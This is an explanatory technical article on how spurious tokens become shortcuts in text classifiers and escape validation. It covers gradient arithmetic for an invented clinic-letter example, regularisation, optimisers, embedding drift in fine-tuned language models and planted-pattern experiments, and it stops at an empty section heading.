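# Out-of-Distribution Artefacts in Text Classifiers: How Spurious Tokens Gain Weight in Training and Escape Validation

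## What is an out-of-distribution artefact in a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document one label from a fixed list. Mail providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and hospitals use them to find patients whose notes mention, for example, drug abuse. To build a classifier, developers collect documents that already carry the right label and run a training procedure that finds which words are associated with each label. The procedure has no information beyond these examples, so if almost every letter from one clinic carries the same label, the clinic's letterhead predicts that label as well as any symptom would, and the trained classifier may depend on the letterhead.

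A spurious token is a word or piece of a word, read by the classifier as one unit, that is correlated with a label in the training documents but has no bearing on what the label means. It becomes an out-of-distribution artefact when a classifier relies on it and the correlation fails outside the training distribution, meaning on documents of a different kind, or from a different place, than those in the training set. A wider pattern in the text can become an artefact in the same way. The term is not settled, and most papers use the terms "shortcuts", "spurious correlations" or "dataset artifacts" instead.

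### From tokens to a label

The simplest classifiers treat a document as a bag of words, using which tokens occur in it but not their order. The classifier stores a number, called a weight, for each combination of token and label. A positive weight counts towards the label and a negative one counts against it. For each label, the classifier adds up the weights of the tokens it finds, then picks the label with the highest total. Training adjusts the weights until the classifier picks the right label for as many training documents as possible.

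*Classification of text documents using sparse features*, an example in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, trains a classifier of this type on 2,034 posts from four internet discussion groups, with 7,831 different tokens. For the group about space, the tokens with the largest average effect are "space", "nasa", "orbit", "moon" and "access". For the group about atheism, they are "keith", "god", "atheists", "people" and "caltech". The odd ones, "keith" and "caltech", come from one participant's email address, which other people quoted in their replies.

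Larger classifiers are harder to interpret. BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that developers often train further for classification, have no single weight for each token, because a token's effect depends on the words around it. Interpreting such a model requires an attribution, a score for how much each token contributed to one particular prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words from a document, records the classifier's prediction for each altered copy, and estimates from those predictions which words mattered most.

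Developers also need to know how often the classifier is right. Its accuracy on the training documents is a poor guide because the weights have already adapted to them, so developers divide the collection into three sets before training. They use the training set to fit the weights, the validation set to compare versions of the model and tune their settings, and the test set to get a final score. Verma (2026) used a conventional split of 70% training, 10% validation and 20% test in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, an audit of a fake-news collection. The split is usually random, so all three sets contain documents from the same sources. A good score on the validation or test set is therefore evidence only of how the classifier will perform on more documents of the same kind.

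### An invented example: the clinic letters

In this invented example, a hospital has 10,000 clinic letters and wants a classifier that identifies patients with a certain disease. Staff have labelled half the letters positive (the patient has the disease) and half negative. One clinic's software prints the code "NX7" on its letters, but the code only identifies a print template. It appears in six letters, all of them positive. The common word "review" appears in 4,000 letters, 52% of which are positive. The developers train the classifier on 8,000 letters and hold out the other 2,000, chosen at random, for validation.

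"NX7" and "review" are both spurious tokens, but "review" is very common and only weakly correlated with the label, while "NX7" is the opposite. The validation set will contain about 800 letters with the word "review", about 416 of them positive, so relying on the word slightly improves a classifier's performance in both training and validation. If the classifier does rely on it, "review" is a shared artefact, meaning one that occurs in both the training and validation documents and improves performance on both.

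"NX7" is rare and occurs with only one label. On average, 1.2 of the six letters that contain it are in the validation set, and there is about a 26% chance that none are. If none are, "NX7" can only be a training-only artefact, one that occurs in training documents and in few or no validation documents. The validation score would then be the same whatever weight the classifier gave the code.

Real clinical notes contain many features that could play the same role as "NX7". *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) lists templates, section headers, separators, repeated boilerplate and coding patterns specific to one institution.

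A shared artefact can also be far stronger than "review". Verma's collection contains 21,417 real articles, all from the newswire Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The word "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and any random split reproduces that imbalance in every part. Deleting the word, the topic labels and duplicate articles lowered the classifier's F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. F1 combines the share of articles the classifier labels fake that are fake with the share of fake articles it catches, and a perfect score is 1. The classifier could still identify the source from Reuters house style, so a definition of artefacts has to cover patterns as well as single tokens.

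These counts alone do not prove that a model relies on a token. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) illustrate this in *UNMASK* with the word "never" in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present, but that does not establish whether a model trained on MNLI uses the word. When they tested BERT and RoBERTa on the same data, BERT used some cues for "contradiction" that did not affect RoBERTa. Similarly, six positive letters make "NX7" a spurious token, but whether it is an artefact depends on whether the model uses it.

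### Two ways to fail on new documents

Suppose the classifier has given "NX7" a large positive weight and is then used at a second hospital, where the code instead marks letters from a vaccination clinic. Most of those patients are healthy, but the token pushes their letters towards a positive label.

Ordinary words cause the same problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) gives the example of a film-review classifier trained on reviews in which "performances" appeared mostly with praise. Such a classifier may classify "lackluster performances" as positive. The researchers trained RoBERTa on Amazon reviews selected so that "book" went with positive ratings and "movie" with negative ones. It scored 95.7% on test reviews with the same slant, but 53.3%, close to chance, on reviews without the slant that each contained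 at least one of the two words. The slant was deliberately strong, so these results show how severe the failure can be but are little evidence of how common it is. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) found a similar failure with actors' names that appeared in only 1% of the training reviews. The model misclassified every review in which an actor's name appeared with the opposite sentiment to the one it had in training.

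The other failure happens when the token is missing. Because the artefact already predicted the right label in training, the classifier learned less from the real evidence and can misclassify documents without the artefact. This hardly matters for "NX7", because thousands of other positive letters lack the code and the classifier had to learn to classify those from their other words. The risk grows with the share of a class that contains the artefact.

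*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) describes an extreme case in classifiers that try to tell human writing from machine writing. In the scientific-paper part of the training data, a simple model could predict the right label from the whitespace with about 99% confidence. A detector trained on the raw text reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.995 to 0.997 on held-out text from the same collection. On each of four other benchmarks with clean formatting, it scored 0.333. A program that gives every document the same label would get that score on a balanced test, because one class gets an F1 of two thirds and the other gets zero. The detector had learned nothing it could use without the formatting. The formatting was visible to only one of the two models tested, so an artefact for one classifier may not exist for another.

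Someone inspecting new documents can find a misleading token in the text, but nothing in the text shows that a token is missing.

### The 20 Newsgroups classifier

The standard real example uses 20 Newsgroups, a collection of around 18,000 posts from internet discussion groups on 20 topics. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It took single words as input and classified 94% of held-out posts correctly.

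Then they used LIME to explain its predictions. The words that drove them included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either belief. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were about atheism. It probably came from a technical header line, NNTP-Posting-Host. According to scikit-learn's page *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, almost every group can be distinguished by how often such headers appear. Deleting the headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then picked up the names of people who posted often.

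To test the classifier on other text, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about each of the two subjects, from the DMOZ web directory and from lists that people had compiled. Its accuracy on these pages was 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. They also trained a second version after removing many of the offending words by hand. It was less accurate on the held-out posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%), so a developer choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the version that did worse on the web pages.

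The artefacts explain only part of the fall from 94.0% to 57.3%. Web pages differ from discussion posts in many ways, and even the cleaned classifier lost almost 20 points between the two. The fairer measure of the artefacts' effect is the 11.7-point gap between the two classifiers on the same web pages. Even that gap is probably too low, because the cleaning removed many of the artefacts but not all of them.

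Two later studies cleaned the same collection in other ways and tested on the religion pages. In *FIND* (2020), crowd workers looked at word clouds of what a neural classifier had learned, and the researchers disabled the features that the workers judged irrelevant. Names such as "Keith" and "Schneider" were prominent among the words the classifier associated with atheism. In *GrASP* (2021), Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues searched the training posts for recurring patterns, marked 40 of 133 as irrelevant and removed every post that matched any of those 40.

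| Study | Measure | Held-out posts, before and after cleaning | Religion web pages, before and after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.940 → 0.886 | 0.573 → 0.690 |
| *FIND* | Macro-F1 | 0.853 → 0.828 | 0.731 → 0.799 |
| Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.810 → 0.800 | 0.674 → 0.725 |

The rows can't be compared directly because the models and the exact tasks differ. The direction is the same in all three, but the last row is weak evidence because, over five runs, the scores on the web pages varied by 0.03 before cleaning and 0.06 after, about as much as the gain.

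All of these artefacts were shared between the training and held-out data. The headers and names appeared throughout the collection, so they raised the held-out score, and explaining the classifier's prediction for an ordinary post was enough to expose them. If all six letters containing "NX7" are in the training set, explaining predictions for held-out letters won't expose it.

### Competing names and definitions

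Researchers have studied the problem under several names. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, adds "Clever Hans behaviour" to the three in its title, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was watching the questioner's face. The survey criticises the mostly informal use of these terms. It proposes that a correlation is spurious if it links the label to a feature irrelevant to the task, and that a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. This distinction is close to the one between a spurious token and an artefact.

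A confounder is a third factor that influences both the text and the label. When that factor is the institution a document came from, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) call this confounding by provenance in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*. Mu and Chen use the term "documentation artifacts", and Verma uses "provenance signature".

Researchers disagree about which correlations are spurious. According to the survey, it depends on the task. Water in the background of a photograph is spurious if the aim is to recognise water birds by their bodies, but relevant if the aim is to sort birds by habitat. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes a much stricter view, that in a task requiring language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. Even "amazing" in a film review counts as an artefact,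 since a competent reader knows that it can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence. The paper grants that the word is useful to someone who only wants accurate labels for film reviews. The hospital in the example also only wants accurate labels. A classifier that relies on the name of a symptom does roughly what the hospital wants, even if it sometimes misses a "no" in front of it, but one that relies on "NX7" does not.

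## How does a meaningless token gain weight during training?

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. A token gains weight whenever a larger weight would reduce the loss, and the calculation does not depend on the token's meaning. For a bag-of-words classifier, the calculation is short enough to do by hand, and it explains why the clinic code "NX7" can get a much larger weight than the common word "review".

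### The gradient for one token

With only two labels, the classifier needs just one weight per token, and a letter's score z is the sum of its tokens' weights. The classifier converts this score into a probability p that the letter is positive, using the logistic function p = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%. The score equals the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so a token with weight w multiplies the odds of a positive label by e^w.

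The usual loss is the logistic loss, −log p for a positive letter and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. Let y be 1 for a positive letter and 0 for a negative one. The slope of σ is p(1 − p), so the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is −(1 − p) for a positive letter and p for a negative one, which is p − y in both cases. Raising a token's weight raises the score of the letters that contain the token and leaves all other letters alone. The gradient for that weight, meaning the derivative of the total loss, is therefore the sum of p − y over the letters that contain the token. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction:

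change in w = η × (sum of y − p over the training letters that contain the token)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. A token gains weight as long as the letters containing it are positive more often than the classifier predicts.

Of the 8,000 training letters, about 3,200 contain "review" and 1,664 of those are positive. If the other words in those letters favour neither class on balance, the sum for "review" is 1,664 − 3,200σ(w). It reaches zero when σ(w) = 0.52, so the weight settles at log(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. A weight of that size moves a letter's predicted probability of being positive from 50% to 52%.

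The weight of "NX7" has no such resting point. Suppose all six letters containing it are in the training set. Every y is 1 and every p is below 1, so the sum is always positive, the weight keeps growing, and no finite weight is best. Suppose also that the other words in each letter contribute a fixed log-odds of 0.847, which alone would give a probability of 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.001, the weight of "review" reaches 0.08 in about three steps. The weight of "NX7" is only 0.002 after the first step, but it is about 1.1 after 1,000 steps, 3.2 after 10,000 and 5.5 after 100,000. Its growth slows because the errors on the six letters shrink.

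### What a penalty changes

Developers usually limit this growth by adding a penalty of (λ/2)w² to the loss for each weight, a technique called L2 regularisation or weight decay. The penalty's derivative is λw, so the weight of "NX7" now settles where the two forces balance:

6(1 − σ(0.847 + w)) = λw

At λ = 1 the solution is about 0.9, which would lift a letter from 50% to 71%. At λ = 0.1 it is 2.35, and the same letter rises to 91%. At λ = 0.01 it is about 4.1, and the letter rises to 98%. The weight of "review" hardly changes, because thousands of letters hold it in place. Even at λ = 1 it drops by only about a tenth of one percent. (These figures apply when the loss is a sum over letters. Where a program averages the loss instead, λ has to be 8,000 times smaller to have the same effect.)

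So the penalty mainly affects rare tokens, and it affects them all alike. If the name of an unusual symptom appeared in six positive letters with the same other evidence, it would get the same weight as "NX7".

The penalty also works less well when several spurious tokens always appear together, as they do when a clinic's template prints a fixed block of text. If ten such tokens appeared in the same six letters, each would have a weight of 0.235 at λ = 1, but together they would add 2.35 to the score, as much as "NX7" alone adds at λ = 0.1.

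Experiments with images support the idea that a penalty helps against rare artefacts. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a small pattern to a few training images of one class. They measured how often adding the pattern to a test image clearly raised the predicted probability of that class. In a simple network trained on handwritten digits, the pixels under the pattern had little weight at first and gained more as the number of altered images grew. L2 regularisation and random noise added to the inputs reduced the effect, but gradient clipping, which caps the size of each training step, did not. This fits the calculation above, because capping the steps does not change the weights they converge to.

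### Letters that the real evidence does not fit

Each letter contributes to the gradient in proportion to its error. If the other words in a positive letter already give it a 95% probability of being positive, it contributes 0.05 to the sum. If they give it 30%, it contributes 0.7. Solving the equation for different starting probabilities therefore shows that the weight of "NX7" depends on which six letters happen to contain it.

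| Probability from the other words | Weight at λ = 1 | Effect on a 50% letter | Weight at λ = 0.1 | Effect on a 50% letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.24 | 56% | 1.07 | 74% |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 71% | 2.35 | 91% |
| 0.30 | 1.74 | 85% | 3.60 | 97% |

Wrong labels are the extreme case. Suppose the other words in five of the letters give a probability of 95%, while those in the sixth give 5% because it belongs to a healthy patient whom someone labelled positive by mistake. At the start, the mislabelled letter contributes 0.95 to the sum and the other five contribute 0.25 in total, so most of the early increase in the code's weight comes from one labelling error.

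Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, tested the role of difficulty. They trained a network on ordinary images and ranked the images of one class by their error early in training. Then they drew a line through either the 100 easiest or the 100 hardest, 2% of the class in each case, and trained again. They tested the network on images of another class that carried the same line. It misclassified almost none of these when the line had been on the easiest training images, and nearly all of them when it had been on the hardest.

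With the easy images, the network relied on the line in the first half of training and then stopped. A penalised linear model behaves similarly. As the weights on the real evidence grow, the errors on the easy letters shrink, and the spurious weight's balance point falls.

Mulchandani and Kim also have some evidence from text. In MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, negation words are much more common in contradictions. Removing the hardest training examples from the groups with the spurious pattern raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature the model handles worst) from 65.9% to 75.9%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.1%. The result fits the explanation but doesn't isolate difficulty as cleanly as the image experiment, because removing examples also changes how often negation and contradiction occur together.

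### Features that are learned first

Common artefacts can gain weight without any hard letters, because a network often fits them before it fits the real evidence. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for this. Let α be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and let β^s and β^c be the strengths of the spurious and the real feature. The spurious feature is learned faster at the start if

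β^s(2α − 1) > β^c

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of examples that agree with the spurious feature minus the share that disagree, the same kind of net count that determines a token's first gradient step. At α = 0.9 the factor is 0.8, so a spurious feature just over 1.25 times as strong as the real one gets ahead of it. Early in training, the loss is then low for examples that agree with the spurious feature and high for those that don't, however clear the real evidence is.

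The proof covers an idealised network whose training is close to linear, and nobody can directly measure the two strengths on real data. But Fazla and Hashemi saw the same order in a standard image network trained to tell land birds from water birds. Its output for the background alone levelled off much sooner than for the bird alone. The condition has little relevance to "NX7", which is missing from nearly every letter, but it may well apply to a header that appears in most letters with one label.

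A network that learns a spurious feature first may still rely on it after learning the real one. *Complexity Matters* (2024) used artificial data with true-or-false features and found that weights on spurious features could remain substantial even after the network had learned the real feature confidently. Retraining on more balanced data reduced those weights.

### Memorisation

Memorisation can also stop the real feature from taking over. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) built an artificial dataset with a spurious feature that agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and a weaker real feature that always agreed with it. They scaled up the spurious feature fivefold to make it easier to learn. In one version, the examples contained only these two features. The network learned the spurious feature first, got the other 10% of examples wrong,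 and then shifted to the real feature to correct those errors.

In the other version, each example also had random features of its own. The network used these to memorise the exceptions one at a time, and the training loss fell to zero without the shift. This fits the gradient formula, because once p is close to y for every training example, all the sums are close to zero and nothing is left to raise the weight of the real feature. Bayat and colleagues also proved that a linear model can reach perfect training accuracy while its predictions on new examples follow the spurious feature. This happens as the penalty shrinks towards zero and the dataset grows, provided there are enough of these individual features and the spurious feature is strong enough.

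In clinic letters, patients' names, dates and unusual phrases could all identify individual letters. "NX7" nearly does the same, since it appears in only six letters. If those six are hard to classify, the classifier can use the code to memorise them.

A related experiment shows that even a small linear model with fewer weights than training examples can rely more on a spurious feature than on the real one. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature always matched the label, and a spurious one matched it 90% of the time but had values ten times as large. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but even after 50,000 passes through the training set, it scored below 40% on test data where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

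A model that used only the perfect feature could also have brought the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Puli and colleagues trace the result to the logistic loss. When some set of weights separates the classes perfectly, the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, as with "NX7" but across the whole model. Gradient descent then heads towards the solution that separates the classes with the smallest weights for a given margin (how far each example's score lies on the right side of zero). A feature with large values needs only a small weight, so using it and memorising the exceptions takes smaller weights overall than using the perfect feature. Something similar could happen in a classifier that counts how often each token occurs, if a template prints the same code on every page.

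The same dependence appeared when they added L2 regularisation. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' work on rare patterns, because a penalty has much less influence on a feature present in every example.

For text, the evidence about memorisation is indirect. Bayat and colleagues designed a training method that uses predictions on held-out examples to detect memorisation and shifts training towards examples the model would otherwise get wrong. On MNLI, it raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 73.0% without information about the groups. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the gain was smaller, from 67.2% to 68.1%. Memorisation is probably part of the cause in text, but these results don't show how large a part.

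### Optimisers that favour rare features

Plain gradient descent is slow on rare tokens. In the clinic example, a learning rate above about 0.0025 would make the weight of "review" overshoot and swing back and forth. At any lower rate, "NX7" would take hundreds or thousands of steps to gain much weight. Many optimisers, the procedures that update the weights, avoid this by giving each weight its own step size.

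AdaGrad, an early optimiser of this kind, divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of its squared past gradients. A weight that has rarely received a gradient therefore takes large steps. Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011), in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, designed it to find features that are very predictive but rarely seen. They had informative rare words in mind, but "NX7" is also rare and predictive in the training data.

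Suppose a symptom word appears in 3,200 positive training letters, the optimiser updates the weights after each letter, and every letter has the same error. In one pass through the data, plain gradient descent would move the symptom word's weight 533 times as far as that of "NX7". AdaGrad would move it only about 31 times as far.

Most language models train with Adam, which replaces AdaGrad's sum with a running average, so older gradients count for less. *Understanding Adam Optimizer via Online Learning of Updates* (2024) tested Adam on an artificial problem in which every example had a single feature of its own and all the labels were positive. Adam handled the problem well, but stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, progressed slowly because each step changed only one weight.

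*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap in a small GPT-2 model. SGD made little or no progress on rare words, while Adam improved on words of every frequency. These words were output classes, since the model had to predict them. The hospital's classifier has only two output classes, which are equally common, and "NX7" is an input. Frequency scales the gradient in both cases, so the arithmetic is similar, but the experiment didn't test rare inputs.

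Two later studies limit the claim even for outputs. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) compared batches of 64 and 1,024 examples. SGD did worse than Adam with the large batches, especially on rare tokens, but the imbalance in word frequencies didn't seem to hurt SGD with the small ones.

Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, found that Adam and similar methods can push a rare output word below its true frequency. Each training step pushes the word down slightly when it is not the right answer and up strongly when it is. Adam divides by the recent size of the gradients, which is greatest just after the word appears, so it shrinks the upward push the most. For RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, Kar derived the result for a word that appears at regular intervals. The word ends up with about 77% of its true frequency if the interval equals the time over which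 the optimiser averages past gradients, and about 3% if the interval is ten times as long.

This bias doesn't carry over directly to "NX7". A letter without the code produces no gradient for the code's weight, so only a penalty would lower the weight between appearances.

The choice of optimiser matters most when training stops early. A linear model with a penalty has a single best set of weights, and any optimiser that reaches it gives the same classifier. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further on a specific task, usually stops after a few passes through the data.

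Adaptive steps do not always make artefacts worse. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared Adam and SGD on six benchmark datasets with spurious correlations, and the models trained with Adam did better. In one test the spurious feature was a coloured patch on images of digits, and the Adam-trained network coped better when the researchers reversed the link between patch and label. Plausibly, this is because larger steps for slow-moving weights help the model learn whichever feature is lagging. That feature would be the real evidence when the artefact is common and easy to learn, but the artefact itself when it is as rare as "NX7". None of these studies compared optimisers on a rare spurious token in a text classifier, so the explanation remains untested for rare artefacts.

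### Fine-tuned language models

A fine-tuned language model has a vector for each token rather than a single weight, and training can change both the vector and the layers that process it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, the study that trained RoBERTa on slanted Amazon reviews, Chew, Lin and colleagues examined how these vectors move.

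They sampled 50,000 Amazon reviews and 50,000 comments from Jigsaw, a collection for detecting toxic language. They then removed training texts until "book" appeared only in positive reviews, "movie" only in negative ones and "people" only in toxic comments. Before and after fine-tuning, they passed each token through the model on its own and averaged the last layer's output to get a vector. They then found the tokens with the most similar vectors among the roughly 50,000 in the model's vocabulary.

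Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "flawed", "overwhelmed" and "disappointing". The neighbours of "book" changed from words such as "store" and "library" to "perfect" and "remarkable". The spurious tokens had moved closer to words that express a judgement, and Chew and colleagues argue that this is how they gain so much influence.

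To put a number on the drift, they defined a spurious score. It takes a token's 100 nearest neighbours before fine-tuning, N_i, and its 100 nearest afterwards, N′_i, and feeds them to a reference model f* trained on data without the slant:

spurious score = (1/100) × Σ |f*(N_i) − f*(N′_i)|

Here f* is the predicted probability of one of the two labels, and scores are in percentage points. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the slanted reviews and 0.09 after training on ordinary ones. "People" scored 28.7 and 2.8, respectively. "Film", which had no planted link with either label, scored 0.03 both times.

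Some tokens also drift when nothing has been planted in the data. In SST-2, a collection of film reviews, 92% of the training examples that mention "spielberg" are labelled positive. The token's neighbours changed during training from similar-looking names such as "spiegel" to words such as "exquisite" and "remarkable". In Jigsaw, the neighbours of "Canada" changed from other countries and places to insults. The score works less well as a detector of spurious tokens, since human annotators agreed that only 5 or 6 of the 10 highest-scoring tokens in each dataset were unrelated to the label.

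If drift is the problem, keeping the model close to its original state should help. Chew and colleagues tried four ways of doing this, under the name NFL ("doN't Forget your Language"):

- NFL-F freezes the language model and trains only the final classification layer.
- NFL-CO penalises the distance between each token's output vector and the one the original model gives.
- NFL-CP penalises the squared change in every parameter, Σ(θ − θ₀)², where θ₀ is the original value.
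- NFL-PT freezes the language model but trains some extra input vectors along with the final layer.

NFL-CP is most similar to the penalty in the clinic example, but it pulls the parameters towards their original values instead of towards zero. The table gives accuracy in percent. Each text without the slant contained at least one of the spurious tokens.

| Training | Amazon, slanted | Amazon, no slant | Jigsaw, slanted | Jigsaw, no slant |
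|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
| NFL-F | 89.5 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| NFL-CO | 92.9 | 85.7 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
| NFL-CP | 95.3 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| NFL-PT | 94.2 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Standard fine-tuning on unslanted data | 94.8 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

All four methods recovered much of the lost accuracy, but drift does not explain the whole loss. NFL-F can't change the token vectors, so its spurious score is always zero, yet its accuracy still fell 12 points on the Amazon reviews without the slant. Its final layer must have given weight to the spurious tokens using the frozen vectors, much as a linear classifier would. NFL-CP also allowed more drift than NFL-CO for "movie" (4.8 against 2.3), yet was more accurate.

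NFL-CO and NFL-CP also require choosing how strong to make the penalty. The researchers reported how different strengths affected accuracy both with and without the slant. A hospital with letters from only one source couldn't make that comparison.

### How far the linear account carries over

Some of the calculation for "NX7" holds exactly in a fine-tuned model. The derivative of the loss with respect to the final score is still p − y, so a badly fitted document counts for more than a well-fitted one. A token's input vector still receives gradients only from the documents that contain the token. The final layer is normally linear, and its weights follow the same rule, with the entries of the document's vector in place of the tokens.

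Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, proved a closer link for a very small model with one layer of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer decides how much each token counts. After a single training step from a random start, each token's vector has moved by approximately

(η/2) × α × v

where v is a fixed output direction and α is the token's number of occurrences in positive documents minus its number in negative ones, divided by the total number of tokens. This matches the first step of the linear classifier, when every prediction is 50% and each letter contributes plus or minus one half. In the clinic letters the net count would be 6 for "NX7" and 128 for "review", if each appears once per letter.

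Wu and colleagues then held the token vectors fixed and trained the vector that controls attention. Its length grew without limit, like the unpenalised weight of "NX7". If its direction settles, attention selects every token that appears with only one label. This part of the proof requires each document to contain exactly one such token and all its other tokens to be perfectly balanced between the labels. Real letters would not meet these conditions, but a two-layer model trained on film and business reviews showed a similar relation between word counts and attention.

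For a full-sized model, the weights of 0.9 and 2.35 are only an analogy. The model may split "NX7" into pieces that also occur in other words, in which case letters without the code change those pieces' vectors too. All documents share the same layer parameters, so fitting six letters slightly changes how the model processes the rest, and the contribution of the other evidence changes as well. A token's effect also depends on when in the computation the model uses it. In the experiments with actors' names, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* traced the errors to particular attention heads, small components that combine information from selected tokens. These heads attended to the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. A sum of separate token weights can't represent this effect.

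## How few documents are enough to teach a spurious token?

In the linear calculation, six letters were enough to give "NX7" a substantial weight. To test whether neural networks behave the same way, researchers plant a pattern in a chosen number of training examples with one label and check how the trained model responds to it. In images, one to three examples can have a measurable effect. The text experiments start at about 25 documents, and one used thousands.

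These figures are hard to compare because they mix up three quantities: the number of documents that contain the token, their share of the training data, and how consistently those documents carry one label. "NX7" is low on the first two and high on the third, while "review" is the reverse. An experiment that inserts a single date into one document in eight is therefore poor evidence about a code that appears in six letters, even if the insertion looks small.

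### One to three images

The lowest counts come from a 2022 study of image classifiers by Yang and colleagues. They used two sets of 60,000 training images each, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, and a third set of 50,000 small colour photographs. They picked a target class, added a fixed pattern to anywhere from one to several thousand of its training images, and trained five networks from different random seeds.

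They tried seven patterns. Three were small marks, three were random noise of increasing strength across the whole image, and one imitated the shape of a different digit. To measure what a network had learned, they defined a spurious score (unrelated to the measure of the same name for token vectors). It is the share of test images x for which

f(x with the pattern) − f(x) > ε

Here f is the predicted probability of the target class and ε is one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for these collections. With the strongest noise pattern, the score was significantly higher with three altered images, at most 0.006% of the training data, than with none. This held for both target classes tested in all three collections. The small marks generally produced lower scores, and a code at the top of a letter is probably more like a small mark than noise across the whole image.

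An image can get a high score without being misclassified, because the probability of the target class can rise from 5% to 20% without changing the prediction. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy after adding the pattern to every test image outside the target class. The strongest noise lowered this accuracy even for networks trained without it. Accuracy began to drop further when around 10 to 100 training images were altered, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the data. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely moved, with a standard deviation across all the networks of 0.1 percentage points for the digits, 0.3 for the photographs and 1.0 for the clothing.

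Yang and colleagues also analysed a simple linear regression model. In that model, the pattern's effect jumps as soon as the share of altered examples rises above zero, provided the pattern is strong compared with the random variation in the same features. A template code meets that condition well because the software either prints it or doesn't.

Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks*, found that networks could memorise a feature that appeared in a single training image, even before they had begun to overfit in general. Two of their other results don't fit well with the account of training given so far. How hard the image was to learn only weakly predicted memorisation, and regularisation made memorisation more likely, whereas Yang and colleagues found that an L2 penalty reduced the effect. The two groups used different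 scores, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to rely on a penalty to remove a one-off feature. According to *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022), the random seed also affects whether a network memorises such a feature, so two developers with the same data could get different results.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues tested a natural pattern, the setting in which an object was photographed, such as autumn or water. They removed every training image with a chosen setting, then put some back from one object class only. When they put back ten images, the network assigned significantly more test images of other objects in that setting to this class in only five of nine trials.

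### A few dozen film reviews

The closest equivalent for text is *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, the study of actors' names. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens fine-tuned GPT-2 on 24,862 film reviews. In a small share of these reviews, they replaced the names so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then tested the model on three versions of about 10,000 reviews, with the original name, the "good" actor's name and the "bad" actor's name.

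Planting a name in 0.1% of the training reviews, about 25 reviews, already had a clear effect. At 0.3%, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original name to 54% with the "bad" actor, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "good" actor. The average drop was 33 points. (The paper gives this share as 0.03% in one place, but the 72 reviews it mentions there are 0.3% of the training set.) The complete failure described earlier occurred at 1%, about 250 reviews.

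Real actors' names are more realistic than a coloured square, but the design still makes the artefact easier to learn. The researchers cut each review down to two sentences around a name, and the model classified only 77% of the unaltered excerpts correctly. With so little other evidence, the model would have had large errors on many training reviews, which it could reduce by giving weight to the name. A classifier that reads whole reviews might need more than 75 examples to be misled as badly.

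### Thousands of reviews with a date

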